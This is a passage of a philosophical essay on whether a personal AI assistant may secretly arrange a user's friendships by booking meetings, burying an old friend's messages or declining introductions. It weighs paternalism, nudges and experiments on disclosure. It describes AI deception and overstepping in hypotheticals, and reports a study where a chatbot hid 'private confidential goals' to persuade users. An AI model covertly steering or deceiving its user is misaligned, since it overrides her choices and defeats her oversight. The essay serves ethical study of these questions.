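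The other answer is that a good end can excuse manipulation but doesn't stop it from being manipulation. Susser and colleagues hold that manipulating a kidnapper to save the victim may be justified, but that it still does a harm that has to be weighed against the benefit. A case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is closer to Nadia's. Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into staying away. It seems plausible that he did the right thing, but also that it would have been better to find another way. If so, something counted against the manipulation even though it helped her carry out her own decision. Massimo Renzo's explanation is that Irving is still imposing an end on Tonya, that of achieving her goal, instead of leaving her free to decide whether and how to pursue it.

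Arranging a relationship may also be manipulative even if it harms no one. Greenspan discusses Tom Sawyer, who pretends to enjoy whitewashing a fence until his friends pay him to let them do it. No one is worse off, but it still seems natural to say he manipulated them. Cohen goes further and argues that manipulation isn't typically bad, since people use mild forms of it all the time to put each other at ease.

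The choice between the two answers affects what Nadia's assistant should do. If a good end stops the silent booking from being manipulation, the assistant may have no reason to prefer the open suggestion in case 1, provided that both would lead to the same friendship. If the booking is still manipulation and a good end only excuses it, then being able to suggest Tom openly is a reason against booking silently.

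The second answer is safer for software. If the definition depended on the influencer's sincere beliefs, an assistant that was sincerely wrong about Ruth, as Nadia's could easily be, would not count as manipulating anyone. Calling the booking manipulation means that someone has to justify it, though it leaves open whether Nadia's own good could be the justification.

### Whether a friendship is worth less if someone staged its beginning

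Suppose Nadia goes to the event, she and Tom become a couple, and ten years later they learn from the assistant's log that it picked the event because Tom would be there. Even if the assistant did wrong, that doesn't settle whether their relationship is worth any less. Philosophers of manipulation mostly discuss what a manipulator does to a person, and little seems to have been written about the worth of a relationship that results.

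The argument that the friendship is worth less starts from the fact that people value having chosen each other. Part of what distinguishes a friend from a cousin or a colleague is that no one assigned them. For ten years, Nadia has believed that she and Tom found each other, but it turns out they met because software judged that she would be better off with him. Susser and colleagues argue that hidden influence deprives people of authorship over their decisions. Nadia might feel that her relationship with Tom is no longer entirely their own creation.

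The reply is that most friendships start from circumstances the friends didn't choose, such as living on the same staircase. Sometimes someone else chose them. The Air Force Academy decided which students would live in adjacent rooms, but two old friends from the same squadron wouldn't normally think less of their friendship because of that. On this view, what matters is what people make of the opportunity. The assistant put Nadia and Tom in the same room for one evening, but it didn't make them laugh at the same jokes or look after each other when they were ill.

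The duties friends have to each other support the reply. *three friendships and lots of questions* approaches friendship through role ethics, the study of the duties and rights that come with a role such as colleague, parent or lifeguard. A lifeguard who got the job through a clerical error still has to rescue swimmers. If friendship works similarly, Tom owes Nadia the same care and honesty however they met.

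The one remaining difference is that the booking, unlike an accident, had a purpose. Nadia and Tom may reasonably resent that the assistant had a plan for them and hid it. But this is a complaint about the assistant, and it doesn't show that anything is wrong with their relationship. Since that evening, they have chosen each other many times, knowing each other far better than they did then. They have lost a true story of how they met, which is a real but small loss.

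The answer changes if the assistant did more than book one event. Suppose the log shows that it also declined introductions to other people and let an old boyfriend's messages sink in her inbox. Nadia kept choosing Tom, but the assistant had reduced her alternatives without telling her. Her later choices were supposed to make up for the staged beginning, and now they look partly staged too. *The Truman Show* is a film about a man whose whole life is secretly a television programme. Susser and colleagues say people ought to be able to assume that they aren't living on its set, and Nadia could no longer be sure of that.

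It also matters who was behind the plan. If Tom had asked his own agent to arrange the meeting, the log would show that he had let Nadia believe in a coincidence for ten years. Noggle thinks genuine friendship depends on an implicit agreement not to manipulate each other. Tom would have come close to breaking such an agreement with Nadia, whereas an assistant acting alone doesn't break any agreement between them. Even that might be forgivable if Sarah Buss, another philosopher, is right that romance often involves a good deal of manipulation and may even require it.

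Nadia and Tom may well say they are glad the assistant did it. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people after a change whether they approve of it, though they note that philosophers dispute whether one can compare a person's earlier and later selves in this way. Here, the two people approving are a couple only because of the booking. Others whose assistants did the same may have spent ten unhappy years together, or disliked each other at once and never learned why they met. Nadia and Tom's approval is good evidence that their relationship is worth having, but much weaker evidence that the assistant was right to arrange it in secret.

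## Can a person's own good justify arranging their relationships?

If Nadia found out about the silent booking, her assistant could reply that it had acted for her own good. Philosophers call it paternalism when someone interferes with a person's choices, without consent, on the grounds that the person will be better off. They mostly discuss paternalism by governments, such as laws that make motorcyclists wear helmets. But doctors, parents and friends can be paternalistic too, and many of the arguments also apply to an assistant.

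### Mill's objection

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may force people to do things only to prevent harm to others. He wrote that a person's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant" for force. But he also wanted people to do much more to promote the good of others, so he would presumably not have objected to the open suggestion in case 1.

In his 1972 essay *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin finds two arguments against paternalism in Mill. The first is that other people know and care less about your life than you do, so they usually make things worse when they interfere. The second is that choosing how to live is valuable in itself, even if you choose badly.

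The practical argument is weaker against Nadia's assistant than against a government. Mill thought even the most ordinary person knew far more about their own feelings and circumstances than anyone else could. But the assistant has read Nadia's mail and may remember what she wrote about Ruth better than she does. It is also trying to make her life go well. Hausman (2018), a philosopher who has criticised nudges, concedes that a wise, well-informed older sibling who sought his good could make better decisions for him than he does. If the assistant were like that sibling, Mill's practical argument would give it little reason to hold back. Dworkin adds that this kind of argument can't support an absolute ban, because interfering sometimes does more good than harm.

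The second argument applies no matter how much the assistant knows. Even if it picked better friends for Nadia than she would have, she would still have lost the choice. But Dworkin points out that this argument permits some paternalism too. Mill himself thought the law should not enforce a contract in which people sell themselves into slavery, because they would be giving up all their later choices. By the same reasoning, someone might be justified in interfering with a relationship that was destroying a person's ability to choose.

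### Different kinds of paternalism

Dworkin later gave a more exact definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. One person treats another paternalistically by interfering with their liberty or autonomy without their consent, and only because doing so will supposedly benefit them. The interference can be paternalistic even if the other person doesn't object to it or know about it.

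The first condition, interference with liberty or autonomy, is the hardest to apply. Dworkin isn't sure whether a wife who hides her sleeping pills from a suicidal husband meets it. But he thinks lying clearly does, as does withholding information that someone has a right to. Nadia surely has a right to know that someone has offered to introduce her to a person, so the assistant acts paternalistically when it declines the offer for her in case 6. The open suggestion doesn't interfere with her liberty or autonomy. The silent booking in case 2 is less clear, because it depends on whether Nadia has a right to know why the assistant picked that event.

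Paternalists disagree about when interference is justified. In Mill's example, a man is about to cross a damaged bridge, and nobody can warn him because nobody there speaks his language. A soft paternalist would stop him only to find out whether he knows about the damage, and would let him cross if he knows and still wants to. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even then. Paternalists also disagree about whether one may correct only the means people choose or also their ends. The table applies these views to Ruth's borrowing.

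| View | When interference can be justified | What it might mean for Nadia and Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Soft | To check that a choice is informed and voluntary | Making sure Nadia knows how much she has lent |
| Hard | Sometimes even if it is both | Keeping them apart although Nadia knows |
| Means only | If people's choices defeat their own aims | Stopping loans that use up Nadia's savings for a flat she wants more |
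| Ends too | Also if people's aims are mistaken | Deciding that Nadia shouldn't value loyalty above money |

The assistant may be right about what would make Nadia happier without knowing her aims. People often stand by an old friend who makes their life harder, for reasons other than their own happiness. If Nadia is loyal to Ruth in this way, an assistant that steers her towards Tom replaces her aim with its own, even if it predicts her moods perfectly.

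### The argument that someone has to choose the order

In *Libertarian Paternalism*, the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argue that some paternalism is harmless and unavoidable. They imagine the director of a company cafeteria who finds that the order of the food affects what people choose. She could arrange it to make customers better off, arrange it at random, or try to make them as obese as possible. The first option is paternalistic, but Thaler and Sunstein doubt that anyone would recommend the other two. They call an arrangement a nudge if it predictably changes people's behaviour without removing options or changing incentives much. A standard example is a pension scheme that enrols employees automatically but lets them leave.

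Order can matter even in a short list. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) discusses experiments in which people with no strong prior preference favored the first salesperson they met, or the first of two products, even when the second came only seconds later. If Nadia doesn't much mind how she spends Thursday evening, putting Tom's invitation at the top will probably make her more likely to choose it.

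An assistant that handles mail is in much the same position as the cafeteria director. Putting the newest messages first favours whoever wrote most recently, and putting urgent ones first favours Nadia's boss over all her friends. Thaler and Sunstein are right at least that every order helps someone, so the assistant will affect her friendships whether or not it considers them.

The assistant can't avoid affecting Nadia's friendships, but this doesn't entitle it to favour the ones it prefers. A cafeteria director can't easily ask each customer how to arrange the food, but the assistant works for one person and talks to her every day, so it could ask Nadia whose messages she wants to see first instead of guessing.

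The argument also applies only to choices that someone has to make one way or another. Emails in an inbox have to appear in some order, but nobody has to invent a compliment for Tom or turn down an introduction. The blog Healthcare Economist makes a similar point about regulation, which is that if there is going to be a rule, its details may as well help people, but there doesn't have to be a rule.

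### Control over one's own deliberation

In a 2010 essay quoted at length in Collins's *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (2018), Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch reply to the case for nudges by distinguishing freedom from autonomy. Freedom concerns the alternatives people can choose, while they define autonomy as people's control over their own evaluations and deliberation. A nudge can leave every alternative in place and still reduce autonomy if it exploits a flaw in people's judgement, such as inattention.

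Hausman and Welch deny that nudges are always milder than laws. Suppose that subliminal messages worked very well, and a government used them on television to make people brush their teeth. Hausman and Welch think this could threaten liberty, in a broad sense, more than fining drivers who don't wear seat belts. A driver who resents the law still decides to put the belt on, though from a limited set of options, while the viewer's decision reflects the government's tactics.

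Hausman and Welch accept that shaping people's choices must be permissible if nobody can avoid it. They also don't object to cooling-off periods, which counteract hasty judgement without pushing people towards either option. But they think it matters whether the shaping is deliberate, even if chance would have influenced people just as strongly. Nadia is unlucky if Ruth's messages end up low in her inbox because Ruth writes at odd hours, but if the assistant puts them there to weaken the friendship, it is substituting its judgement for Nadia's.

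One difficulty is that honest persuasion also exploits people's weaknesses. When the assistant openly suggests Tom, Nadia may accept partly because it sounds friendly and confident. Hausman and Welch admit that purely rational persuasion may be impossible, but still see a large difference between trying to give someone good reasons and trying to exploit their inattention.

Conly argues in *Against Autonomy* that nudges don't go far enough. She thinks people reason so badly that governments should ban some harmful things, including cigarettes. In her view, nudges give us "the worst of both worlds" because they don't respect people's ability to reason, yet they leave the bad options available, and many people go on choosing them. She thinks interference is justified whenever its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, including the psychological ones.

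Conly is defending laws made by an elected government, not an assistant that quietly removes bad options from Nadia's social life, and she says she isn't suggesting that individuals interfere in each other's lives. One of her reasons is that everybody reasons badly in similar ways, so no group is entitled to power over the rest. Even if an AI system reasoned better than any of us, Conly's test would still require comparing costs and benefits, and Nadia can't report the cost of an introduction she has never heard of.

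### Whether Nadia can refuse

The usual defence of nudges is that people can ignore them. In reply to critics, Sunstein (2015) argues in *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction* that people keep their full agency, because nudges preserve freedom of choice and people always choose within some arrangement of options. This defence works well for the open suggestion, which Nadia can refuse. It works less well for the silent booking, because she can skip the event but can't turn down the plan for her to meet Tom there.

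The cafeteria comparison fails completely for the introduction that the assistant declines in case 6. Customers in the cafeteria can still see the cake on a lower shelf, but the assistant has removed Nadia's option without her knowing she had one. This isn't a nudge by Thaler and Sunstein's own definition. It is closer to one of Conly's bans, but without a public law that people could read and oppose.

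The sunken messages are harder to judge, because Nadia could find them at any time. But supporters of nudges generally want them to be easy to avoid, and Nadia could avoid this one only by searching for messages she has no reason to think exist. Delay also matters more here than with a pension. An employee who leaves the scheme after a year has lost little, but if Ruth gets no answers for a year, she will probably stop writing. Nadia can still ring her then, but the friendship may be past saving, even though Nadia never decided to end it.

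Nadia could have rung Ruth all along, but supporters of nudges can't easily take this as a sign that the friendship didn't matter much to her. They favour automatic pension enrolment because people often fail to sign up for things they want. By the same reasoning, Nadia could want Ruth's friendship and still not ring her.

### What the assistant would have to know

Thaler and Sunstein's standard for a good nudge is that it makes people better off "as judged by themselves". As Pettigrew explains it, a nudge meets this standard if people with all the relevant evidence and no biases would say afterwards that they were glad someone nudged them. Being glad about the result isn't enough, since Nadia might love Tom's company and still wish she had found it without help.

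To meet this standard, the assistant would have to know what is good for Nadia, what she would think about it after careful reflection, and how her relationships with Tom and Ruth would develop. It can learn something about each from her messages, but Hausman (2022) objects in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* that people don't have a stable ranking of their options for a nudger to discover. If Nadia has no settled view, more data about her wouldn't help.

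Statistics about other people can also mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives an invented example from the philosopher Sarah Moss's work on probability. Suppose half of all people who give birth call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who plans to decline one shouldn't put her own chance at 50%. Similarly, even if the assistant knew that most people are happier after drifting away from friends who borrow money, it would also have to know that Nadia isn't an exception. She might be one if, for example, Ruth once supported her through a bad year.

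A deeper problem is that relationships change what people value. The same encyclopedia entry describes how this happens in love. Sharing a smile, a coffee or a dinner doesn't change anyone's life, but after several decades together a person's tastes, plans and view of the world may be different. After ten years with Tom, Nadia would judge the booking by values that came partly from him. If she had stayed close to Ruth instead, she might have had other values and been just as glad.

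Pettigrew gives an example of how this affects the test. Someone deciding whether to adopt a child currently values a child-free life at 12 and life as a parent at 8. As a parent, they would value parenthood at 128 and a child-free life at 4. They would be glad afterwards that someone had nudged them to adopt, but only because adopting had changed their values.

Asking people both before and after doesn't fully solve the problem. In Pettigrew's second example, someone now values parenthood at 128 and a child-free life at 120. After becoming a parent, they would value the same two lives at only 12 and 8. They would prefer parenthood at both times, although becoming a parent would leave them with a life they valued very little.

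Pettigrew's solution is to take a weighted average of a person's present and future values, and to ask both before and after the nudge whether that average favours it. Suppose present values count for three-quarters and future values for a quarter. In the first example, parenthood scores ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, which is more than 12, so the nudge passes the test beforehand. It also passes afterwards if the parent gives most weight to their new values. In the second example, parenthood scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99, which is less than 120, so the nudge fails.

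The result depends on the weights. In the first example, the nudge would fail if the person gave their future values a weight below one-thirtieth, and Pettigrew allows people to give little weight to a future self who seems alien to them. He suggests that nudgers could estimate the weights from what people say and how they have chosen before. An assistant has far more of this evidence than a government. But Pettigrew accepts that many people have never settled the weights. If Nadia has never thought about how much she cares about the views of the person she might become with Tom, an assistant can't find the answer in her mail.

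These difficulties matter less for small changes. Nadia has had friends before, so she and her assistant can make a reasonable guess about how an evening with Tom will go, and if it goes badly she doesn't have to repeat it. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit recommended approaching life-changing decisions in small, reversible steps, such as living together before getting married. The steps in case 4 are small too, but Nadia can't reverse them because she doesn't know about them.

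Akhlaghi (2022), in *Transformative experience and the right to revelatory autonomy*, argues that outsiders often can't know how a life-changing choice will turn out for someone else, and that people have a moral right to find out for themselves who they will become. Others may interfere only if something outweighs this right, such as preventing serious harm. The right is stronger when a choice is more likely to change someone's core values, so it protects a decision to go to university more than a decision to try a first cheeseburger. Most introductions probably won't change anyone's core values, but an assistant that declines to make them can't tell which one would have led to a marriage.

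Akhlaghi thinks even open persuasion can violate the right. According to a University of Cambridge summary, he objects to people who offer reasons as if they had special knowledge of what an experience would be like for someone else. On his view, the assistant could tell Nadia she might like Tom. But if she were thinking of moving abroad with him, it shouldn't talk her out of it by claiming to know how she would feel there.

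### A fraudster or an abusive partner

Suppose Nadia, lonely in her new city, becomes close to Victor, whom she has met only online. The assistant notices that his photographs appear elsewhere under three other names and that he has started asking for money. The assistant has much more reason to intervene here than in her friendship with Ruth, because Nadia is mistaken about a fact, could lose her savings, and may have nobody else close enough to notice.

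Even a soft paternalist would want to act, because Nadia is like the man who doesn't know the bridge is damaged. Unlike in that case, the assistant can talk to her. Dworkin holds that people who lack the facts need education and warnings. He also says that anyone who wants to interfere bears a heavy burden of proof and must use the least restrictive method that works, even if it is expensive or inconvenient. He was writing about laws, but the same limits make sense for an assistant. It should show Nadia the photographs and tell her plainly that Victor is probably a fraud.

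Nadia may not believe a warning. Conly imagines someone about to drink antifreeze in the belief that it is a sports drink. If he doesn't believe her warning, she will grab his arm. Most people would agree with her, and the example supports doing more than warning Nadia. But Conly grabs his arm openly, so the example doesn't support acting in secret. The assistant could refuse to send Victor any money and tell Nadia why. It could also hold the payment for a day. Dworkin thinks rational people would accept similar waiting periods for drastic decisions they might make while afraid or depressed.

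Nadia could also authorise stronger measures in advance. Dworkin's example is Odysseus, who ordered his men to tie him to the mast and ignore his later pleas, because he knew what the Sirens' song would do to him. While she is thinking clearly, Nadia could tell the assistant never to send money to anyone she hasn't met, whatever she says later.

The best argument for secrecy is that all of this might fail. Victor may have told Nadia to expect such warnings, and she could switch the assistant off and pay him through her bank. Secretly hiding his messages might save her. If the assistant were certain to be right, the benefit could well outweigh the wrong of deceiving her.

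But the assistant won't be certain. Sharma and colleagues found that a chatbot had called people's partners "toxic" after hearing only one side. If the assistant warns Nadia openly and is wrong, she can correct it, perhaps because she knows why Victor uses other names. But if it wrongly hides his messages, she loses a friend and never learns why. Even if it is right to suspect him, hiding the messages teaches her nothing about the fraud, and she may trust another fraudster. At most, the example justifies holding a payment for a few hours until the assistant can reach her, and telling her as soon as it can.

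If Nadia's partner is abusive and reads her phone, a message warning her about him could put her at risk. The assistant should then wait until it can reach her alone, and help her hide the conversation from him. The danger is a good reason to keep secrets from the partner, but not from Nadia.

The kind of help Nadia needs also matters. Abusive partners often isolate their victims from friends, leaving them with fewer choices and fewer people to turn to. Mill's exception for slavery contracts suggests that protecting someone's ability to choose can justify more interference than making them happier can. But an assistant that secretly cut off more of Nadia's contacts would isolate her further, so it would do better to make sure she sees Ruth's messages.

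## Does the arranging have to be secret to work?

Hiding a fraudster's messages from someone without telling them is easiest to defend if an open warning would fail. Secrecy in ordinary arranging needs a similar defence. If Nadia would become just as close to Tom after an open suggestion, her assistant gains nothing by booking the event without telling her, and even a small objection to secrecy is enough to rule it out. Experiments on nudges and chatbots mostly suggest that an influence still works when people are told about it, although none of them involved friendships.

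### What counts as open

Defenders of nudging often rely on the publicity principle, which they take from the philosopher John Rawls. Under this principle, an influence is acceptable only if the people behind it could defend it in public. *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* argues that a nudge can meet this standard and still be unacceptable.

One problem is that the principle requires little disclosure. The maker of Nadia's assistant could announce that it sometimes arranges for users to meet people they might like. Many users would approve, and the company could defend the policy sincerely, but Nadia would still not know which of her evenings the assistant had arranged.

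Bovens (2008), in *The Ethics of Nudge*, distinguishes between announcing a type of influence and making each use of it recognisable. He imagines a government that fights obesity by splicing subliminal pictures of happy carrot-eaters into a television programme. The government could announce that it uses such pictures, but no viewer could notice one. In a cafeteria that puts the healthy food first, by contrast, any customer can see how the food is arranged.

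Bovens asks only that a watchful person could recognise each use of these techniques and object to it. He doesn't require a sign next to the food, because he thinks the techniques "work best in the dark". Without his safeguard, a government allowed to use subliminal pictures could also use them to advertise itself before the next election.

The statement "My assistant sometimes arranges meetings" discloses a type of influence, but it doesn't help Nadia tell whether Thursday's quiz night in her calendar was chosen for Tom or for the quiz, because both would look the same. *Notes on the limits of nudge* gives a more detailed test: whether the people affected can work out who is influencing them, for what purpose and by what means. Nadia might guess that the assistant picked the quiz night, but not why, so the quiz night fails the test. The sunken messages and the declined introduction fail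 it too.

It doesn't help much that Nadia can skip the quiz. De Marco and Douglas argue in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility* that people can find a nudge easy to resist even if it isn't transparent.

A general announcement matters more if Nadia chose the assistant because of it. Bovens thinks people have little to complain about if they pick a partner who arranges the fridge to keep them healthy. He worries that governments also nudge the minority who voted against nudging. An assistant that serves only Nadia doesn't have that problem with her, but she still needs a way to check that it is doing what she agreed to.

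### What happens when people know about a nudge

Bovens wrote that nudges work best in the dark, and researchers have since tested that prediction. Most of them used defaults, which are options that take effect unless a person changes them.

In *Warning*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) used advance directives, which record what treatment people would want if they were dying and too ill to say. The participants were graduates of Carnegie Mellon University and readers of the New York Times, and knew the forms were hypothetical. Each form came with answers already ticked for five treatments, such as a feeding tube. The researchers randomly chose whether the ticked answers favoured a longer life or greater comfort, and whether people learned about this before or after filling in the form.

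Among people who hadn't yet been warned, 46.9% chose comfort when it was the default and 30.2% when it wasn't, a gap of 17 percentage points. Among those warned beforehand, the gap was 10 points. The warning seems to have reduced the default's effect without eliminating it. The researchers had also told people that other participants' forms had the opposite answers ticked, so nobody had much reason to take the default as advice.

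The people who learned about the default afterwards then filled in a second form with nothing ticked, and an 11-point gap remained. This is good news for anyone who wants to disclose a nudge without losing its effect, but it also means that telling people afterwards may not undo much. If the assistant told Nadia in a month that it had been steering her, she might still prefer what it had steered her towards.

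In *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?*, Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues used real money. In a 2016 version of the research, 214 students in Rotterdam each received €10 and could give some of it to a climate fund. Most saw a button that suggested giving €8. Of these, some also read that the suggestion might influence them, some read that its purpose was to encourage larger gifts, and some read both.

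The suggestion raised contributions, and explaining its purpose, with or without the warning about influence, made no significant difference. The results were less clear for students who read only the warning. The researchers had expected the warning to provoke some students into giving less, but they found no sign that it made people angrier or that students who dislike pressure reacted differently.

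*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined 117 results from 23 publications. On average, people went along with a nudge slightly more often when they knew about it. The difference was 0.12 standard deviations (a unit based on how much people's responses vary), with a plausible range of 0.01 to 0.23.

That small increase may not be real. Three methods of correcting for missing or unpublished results disagreed widely, giving estimates of −0.09, −0.04 and 0.40. Some of the disclosures also asked participants to help the researchers, so people may have been responding to the request. About 88% of the results concerned defaults. Only two came from field experiments, both about food, and those showed almost no difference. It seems that disclosure doesn't usually weaken a default much, and that researchers know far less about other kinds of nudge.

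Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, reviewed much of the same research and found a more basic problem in it. Many participants miss the disclosure. In several studies, only about half or fewer could answer a simple question about it. In one pair of experiments, about a third of people noticed a preselected option, and just under 60% did even when the researchers pointed it out. Some of these experiments may therefore be comparing two groups of people who didn't know about the nudge. If an assistant disclosed its matchmaking on a settings page, many users would miss the disclosure too.

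Disclosure weakened some nudges. In one experiment on charity, the share of people who gave away part of a 50-cent bonus fell from 62% to 50% when the nudge was disclosed. In another, people imagined choosing fittings for a flat, and disclosure reduced their choice of luxury fittings but not of environmentally friendly ones. Perhaps people go along with an open nudge if they share its aim and resist if they don't. One experiment can't establish that, but it fits the finding in *Transparent by choice* that people accepted digital defaults more often when whoever set them explained the purpose up front.

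The bots in Shirado and Christakis's game are a closer parallel to Nadia's assistant, because they changed who was linked to whom. Cooperation rose even though the bots were visible.

### A chatbot that argued in secret

The most direct comparison of hidden and open influence by an AI assistant is about politics. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided the voters into three groups.

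For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions. Its instructions, headed "Private confidential goals", allowed it to raise the subject at most once per conversation, and only when it fitted naturally. In simulated conversations, one of the two AI models behind the chatbot kept these instructions secret when asked. The other two groups used the chatbot without the instructions. At the end, one of these two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that plainly argued against each user's view, while everyone else chatted about their impressions of autumn.

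Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from no change. The one open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive measure that combined three questions, the covert argument produced a shift of 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation a shift of 0.36.

People in the open conversation could tell that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, yet many still changed their minds. They were far more likely to say they noticed this than people who had talked about autumn. The researchers don't appear to have announced the chatbot's aim beforehand, so "open" here means that the chatbot didn't disguise it.

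The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of secrecy, because the open chatbot also argued much more. Four in ten people in the covert group never saw an argument about basic income. When the covert chatbot did mention basic income, it typically used 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Adjusting for the people who saw no argument raises the covert effect only to 0.068 standard deviations, so their inclusion can't fully explain why the covert effect was smaller.

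An earlier test on the same platform suggests that it matters how long people discuss a subject and how much attention they give it. The researchers paid users to discuss social media with a chatbot that had similar instructions to present it favourably. Their attitudes moved by 0.168 standard deviations compared with those of users who talked to a balanced chatbot, and some of the change remained three weeks later. An undeclared aim can therefore have a noticeable effect if people spend long enough on the subject. The covert chatbot couldn't ensure this because it had to wait for an opening and keep its argument short to avoid suspicion.

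Secrecy also made users in the covert group slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased, and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend. They still trusted it as much as other users did and used it about as often.

Evidence about political opinion is an imperfect guide to friendship. The covert chatbot could influence users only by talking, and only after they brought up jobs or money. Nadia's assistant controls her calendar and inbox, so it can push every message Ruth sends to the bottom of the inbox without saying anything or waiting for Nadia to raise a subject. Most of what kept the chatbot's influence small would not limit an assistant like hers.

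The effects might also develop differently, since an argument about basic income can fade from memory, while one evening with Tom can lead to another. But Nadia is better protected than the voters were, because she can find out what Tom is like by talking to him, while hardly anyone can check what a basic income would do to the economy. So the experiment gives little reason to think that secret arranging would fail. It is better evidence that an assistant with a good case for Tom would lose little by making it openly.

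### What openness can cost

Being open about the arranging weakens its effect more if people dislike the AI's involvement itself. In Hohenstein and colleagues' experiments, people thought less of partners they suspected of using suggested replies. If Nadia's assistant drafts a friendly note to Tom, he may like it less once he knows the assistant drafted it.

People don't always trust AI less. Stanford Graduate School of Business's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people were more open to an opposing political view, and less hostile to the other side, if they thought an AI had written the message. Perhaps people welcome a messenger with no personal stake in an argument, but want affection to come from the person who claims to feel it. If so, disclosure would weaken the assistant's influence only slightly when it suggests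 an evening with Tom, but much more when it writes Nadia's compliments.

The timing of disclosure seems to matter too. Some studies that Michaelsen reviewed found that announcing a nudge beforehand didn't affect the nudger's reputation. Others found that people thought worse of the nudger if they learned about it afterwards. An assistant that keeps quiet to protect Nadia's trust may therefore lose more of it if she ever reads the log.

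Some of the trust that disclosure destroys was also mistaken. Tom may warm to a note because he thinks Nadia took the time to write it. If her agent wrote it and she only pressed a button, his trust is based on effort she didn't make.

### Why an assistant might need secrecy

An open version of the plan can fail because the plan depends on a false belief, because openness would spoil a spontaneous moment, or because Nadia would say no. The table shows which of these reasons apply in each of the five cases where the assistant hides something.

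| Case | Why secrecy might help | What an open version could look like |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Books the event | Keeps the meeting spontaneous, or avoids a refusal | A note that Tom will be there |
| 3. Reports admiration | Depends on a false belief | Asking Nadia if she likes Tom and if he may know |
| 4. Sinks the messages | Avoids a refusal | Asking Nadia if she wants to see less of Ruth's mail |
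| 5. Selects a fact | Depends on Nadia thinking the selection is fair | Giving the fact together with those in Ruth's favour |
| 6. Declines for her | Keeps Nadia from accepting the offer | Passing on the offer with advice to decline |

A plan that depends on a false belief does need secrecy. A message saying that Nadia admires Tom and that she has never said so would not move him. OkCupid's false match scores, too, could work only on people who believed them. But that doesn't justify the secrecy, because the result comes entirely from Tom's mistake.

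The selected fact may still have its effect after the assistant admits the bias. PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI* covers an experiment in which about half the people who talked to a biased chatbot recognised the bias, but were swayed just as much as the people who didn't. The assistant could tell Nadia that it chose the fact to cool her friendship with Ruth, and the fact might still cool it. Nadia needs to hear the facts it left out more than its reason for choosing that one.

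Spontaneity is a better reason for secrecy. Two people may be awkward together if they know that someone expects them to get on, and a note about Tom could make a relaxed quiz night feel like an audition. People accept surprise parties for much the same reason. But a surprise party stays secret only until the guest arrives, and a considerate host has some idea whether the guest likes surprises.

Nadia's assistant could copy both features. It could ask her in advance whether she would like it to arrange an occasional meeting without warning, and tell her the next morning which evening it had arranged. The evening itself would still be a surprise. If she liked Tom, she would probably still like him after learning that the assistant had arranged the meeting. But telling her afterwards may not undo the influence, so the morning message can't replace her earlier agreement.

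More people will go along with a plan if they can't turn it down. This can look like the most practical reason for secrecy, but every person added this way is someone the assistant has overruled. Suppose that 90 out of 100 users would go to an event their assistant had silently booked, but only 70 would go if they knew it was meant to introduce them to someone. Secrecy brings 20 more people to the event, all of whom would have said no if they had known its purpose.

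This is why a likely refusal counts against the silent booking. If the assistant expects Nadia to say no, it has evidence that she doesn't want the plan. She may also know something it doesn't, such as why she lends Ruth money or why she avoids Tom outside work. By not asking, the assistant loses the chance to learn this and is more likely to be wrong about what is good for her. In case 6 the assistant avoids a yes, but the problem is the same because it stays silent so that Nadia can't overrule it.

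A defender could rightly reply that people often refuse things they would enjoy. Someone who is shy or tired may turn down every invitation and still be glad when a friend drags them out, so it would be a mistake to treat every no as final. But the friend does this openly and stops if the person really objects. The assistant can likewise ask Nadia again on a better day, suggest a shorter evening, or ask whether she wants it to push her when she is reluctant. If she still says no after that, her refusal is probably not just shyness.

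### Whether people would accept it

Surveys about nudges indirectly suggest what people might think of secret arranging. Michaelsen reports that people who only read descriptions of nudges generally find open ones more acceptable than hidden ones. For example, they gave more support to informing employees about a medical plan than to enrolling them in it automatically. People who experience a nudge in an experiment seem to mind secrecy less. In several studies, telling them about the nudge made no difference to how satisfied they were or how free they felt to choose.

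People's attitudes to an assistant might depend on the role they think it has. Reinecke and Earp, with three colleagues, proposed in 2025 that researchers ask people what they expect of AI systems in different roles, such as assistant, colleague or friend. One group would rate how much each role should involve care or authority, for example, and another would then judge particular actions by an AI in that role. The proposal includes no results. The method would suit this subject well, because people may enjoy a friend's matchmaking but object if an assistant did the same.

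Even if most people in a survey approved of the practice in general, Nadia might not. People's answers could also depend on whose place they imagine themselves in. Someone might like having an assistant that quietly finds them better company, but feel differently about being the old friend whose messages it ranks lower.

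## Whose interests count when an agent serves one person and affects another?

If Nadia learned that her assistant had been burying Ruth's messages, she could object that it was supposed to work for her. Ruth can't make that objection, because the assistant never worked for her. What Ruth can reasonably demand of it depends partly on whom it serves.

A personal agent like Nadia's serves one person. It doesn't have to look for ways to improve Tom's or Ruth's life, but it shouldn't lie to them or treat them in ways Nadia herself would have no right to.

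A group agent serves everyone in an office, a village or a circle of friends. If Nadia, Tom and Ruth are all members, the agent owes them equal consideration and needs some way to decide when they want different things. If Ruth isn't a member, perhaps because she lives in another city, she is still a third party.

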